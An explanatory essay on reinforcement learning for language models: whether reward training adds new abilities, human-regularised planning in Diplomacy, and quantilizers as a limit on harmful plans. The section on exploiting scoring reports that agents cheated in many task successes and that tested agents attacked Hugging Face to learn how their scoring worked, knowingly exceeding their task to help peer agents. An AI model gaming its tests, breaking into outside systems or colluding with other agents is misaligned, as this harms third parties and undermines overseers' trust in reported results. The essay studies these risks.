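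*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that changing how often a model produces solutions it already had can't explain all the gains from reward training, because a model may have every skill a task requires without being able to combine them. It also describes research in which reward training mainly helped models carry out methods they already knew, while weak planning continued to limit them on less familiar problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features inside models that had no detectable connection to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, though a connection too weak to detect could have existed from the start.

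Models do much worse when a problem requires a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reward training raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points from a base of 13%, but accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in models writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar features, but mostly failed when the balls behaved in qualitatively different ways, such as repeating a path forever from a special starting position.

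A more capable teacher can supply methods the model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Cai and colleagues used much less help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave a model worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then continued with reward training. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. But the new methods came from the teacher, so this doesn't show that the models would have learned them from reward alone.

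Reviewers of this research have not settled whether reward training expands the range of solutions a model can find. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current reward training mostly preserves the base model's range rather than expanding it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on the task. Reward training makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve and may produce new behavior near the edge of its ability. Both main experiments fit this account. Yue and colleagues tested models released by others on familiar kinds of problem, while Sun and colleagues designed rewards to lead a model to a solution it had not found.

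A solution that is new to a model may still be familiar to people. The puzzles come from a game that people played for fun, and nobody compared the model's solutions with human ones. AlphaGo Zero departed from human corner play, which shows that reward can lead to plans that experts don't make, but it learned without human games. The experiments with language models don't show how often reward training produces a plan that no person would think of.

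### Exploiting the scoring

Reward training favors whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. A test usually checks for some sign of success, such as a correct output, and a model may learn to produce that sign without doing the task. In the KL formula, this is the shortcut, a plan that few people would choose but that scores well.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, found cheating in at least 16% of AI agents' successes on hard tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with other software. The assessment attributes the cheating to incentives from reinforcement learning. It also says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in systems in use, which matters for the argument from instrumental convergence.

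In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

These plans are familiar in one respect. Training text describes at length how students look for old exam papers and companies arrange their accounts to meet a target. A person with an impossible assignment and a careless examiner might well think of cheating. The goal in the Hugging Face case, a passing score, is also easy to understand and much narrower than the goals in Bensinger's argument.

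Agents may act on such plans more often than people would. Most people would reject the idea of breaking into another company to pass a test, if it occurred to them at all. People also fear punishment, get tired and give up. An agent may lack these restraints unless training supplies a substitute, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help and were inclined to help their peers. People who join in group wrongdoing often give similar reasons, but we can't infer from this how many people would have joined the attack.

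To learn whether a cheating rate of 16% is above or below the human rate, researchers would have to give people the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat and similar incentives. Even a large difference would not by itself show that reward training was the cause, since models also learn about cheating from text. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs. The most direct test would be to compare the same model before and after those runs.

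### Searching without leaving human play

If reward pulls a system away from human plans, developers can penalize it for departing from them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write orders in secret, reveal them at the same time, and can rarely win without cooperating. In the version the researchers used, players could not talk, so they had to signal their intentions through their moves.

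Self-play is less effective in Diplomacy than in chess or Go, because a good move depends on how the other players will interpret it. A group of programs that learns from scratch can develop customs that work well within the group but not with people. An earlier program, DORA, learned without human games and became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with others.

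Bakhtin and colleagues began with a network that had learned to imitate human players. Their search looks for orders with a high expected score, but subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the imitation network. After enough rounds of search, the result is approximately

π(orders) ∝ τ(orders) × exp(Q(orders) / λ)

τ is the imitation network's probability, and Q is the average score that the search has found. This is the formula for reward training with a KL penalty, with λ in place of β, but it now applies to a choice on a single turn as well as to training.

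The program, Diplodocus, has two trained versions. Its search models players as having different values of λ, so that some follow human habits closely while others mainly pursue points. It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, 0.0001 after the first turn. At that value, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies a move's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Human habits therefore have little direct effect on the final choice. They influence play mostly through training, which shapes the program's predictions about other players and the set of moves it considers.

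Sixty-two people played in a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one program, without knowing which player was the program. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents. If the score were split equally among the seven players in a game, each would get about 14%.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
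| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot, trained to beat the imitation network | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA, trained without human games | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, but it was clearly stronger than DORA. Three expert players judged the games without knowing who had played each side, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

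The training records are more relevant to language models. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from human play but had no penalty for departing from it. This program became worse at predicting people's moves as training went on, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and remained good at predicting them. So starting from human play was not enough to keep a program close to it, but a penalty during training could keep it close without making it weak.

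*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a later program that combines planning with a language model and negotiates with people in ordinary English. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Diplomacy is an unusually favorable case for training on reward with a penalty for departing from human play, because a player who behaves strangely loses the cooperation of others and therefore points. On many other tasks, a strange plan earns just as much reward, so only the penalty keeps plans humanlike. Staying close to human play also preserves human faults, such as betraying allies.

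### Sampling from the best human plans

A KL penalty limits how far the whole distribution moves, but a particular harmful plan may still become much more common. In the example above, the shortcut became 97 times as common at β = 0.25. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system called a *quantilizer* that sets a limit for every plan. The problem she addressed appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which imagines a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer would choose a plan as follows:

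1. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people make for the task.
2. It ranks the plans by how well they seem likely to achieve the goal.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The plans it keeps become 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, and

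expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If one human plan in a million would cause a disaster and q is 0.01, the probability of a disaster is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that level only if all the disastrous plans rank in the top 1%. The limit holds even if harmful plans rank far too high, so developers don't need to know in advance which plans are harmful.

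A quantilizer's behavior still depends heavily on q. The shortcut in the earlier example has a base probability of 1% and the highest reward, so a quantilizer takes it 10% of the time with q = 0.1 and every time with q = 0.01. The method offers useful protection only against plans that are much rarer among people than q.

Developers would also need to know the base distribution very accurately. To be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one human plan in a million, they would need about three million independent plans with no disasters. They could use a language model's distribution instead, but a quantilizer could amplify its errors. If the model's total variation distance from the human distribution were 0.001, up to about 0.1% of its plans could be disastrous, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to 10%. Written plans also differ from the ones people carry out.

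The guarantee weakens with repeated use. If each of ten thousand independent plans has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A system that quantilizes each step separately can also move much further from human behavior than one that quantilizes the whole plan. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a sequence could be up to 10^10 times as likely as it is among people.

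The method helps least with tasks that people almost never complete. Suppose people succeed in a fraction s of their attempts and cause a disaster in a fraction h. A quantilizer can succeed at most s/q of the time, so it needs a q of about s or less to succeed reliably. The limit on the probability of disaster is then no lower than h/s. If one attempt in ten succeeds and one in a million is disastrous, this limit is one in 100,000. If only one attempt in ten million succeeds, h/s rises to 10, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1. Developers could keep q at 0.01 to limit the danger, but the system would then succeed at most once in 100,000 attempts.
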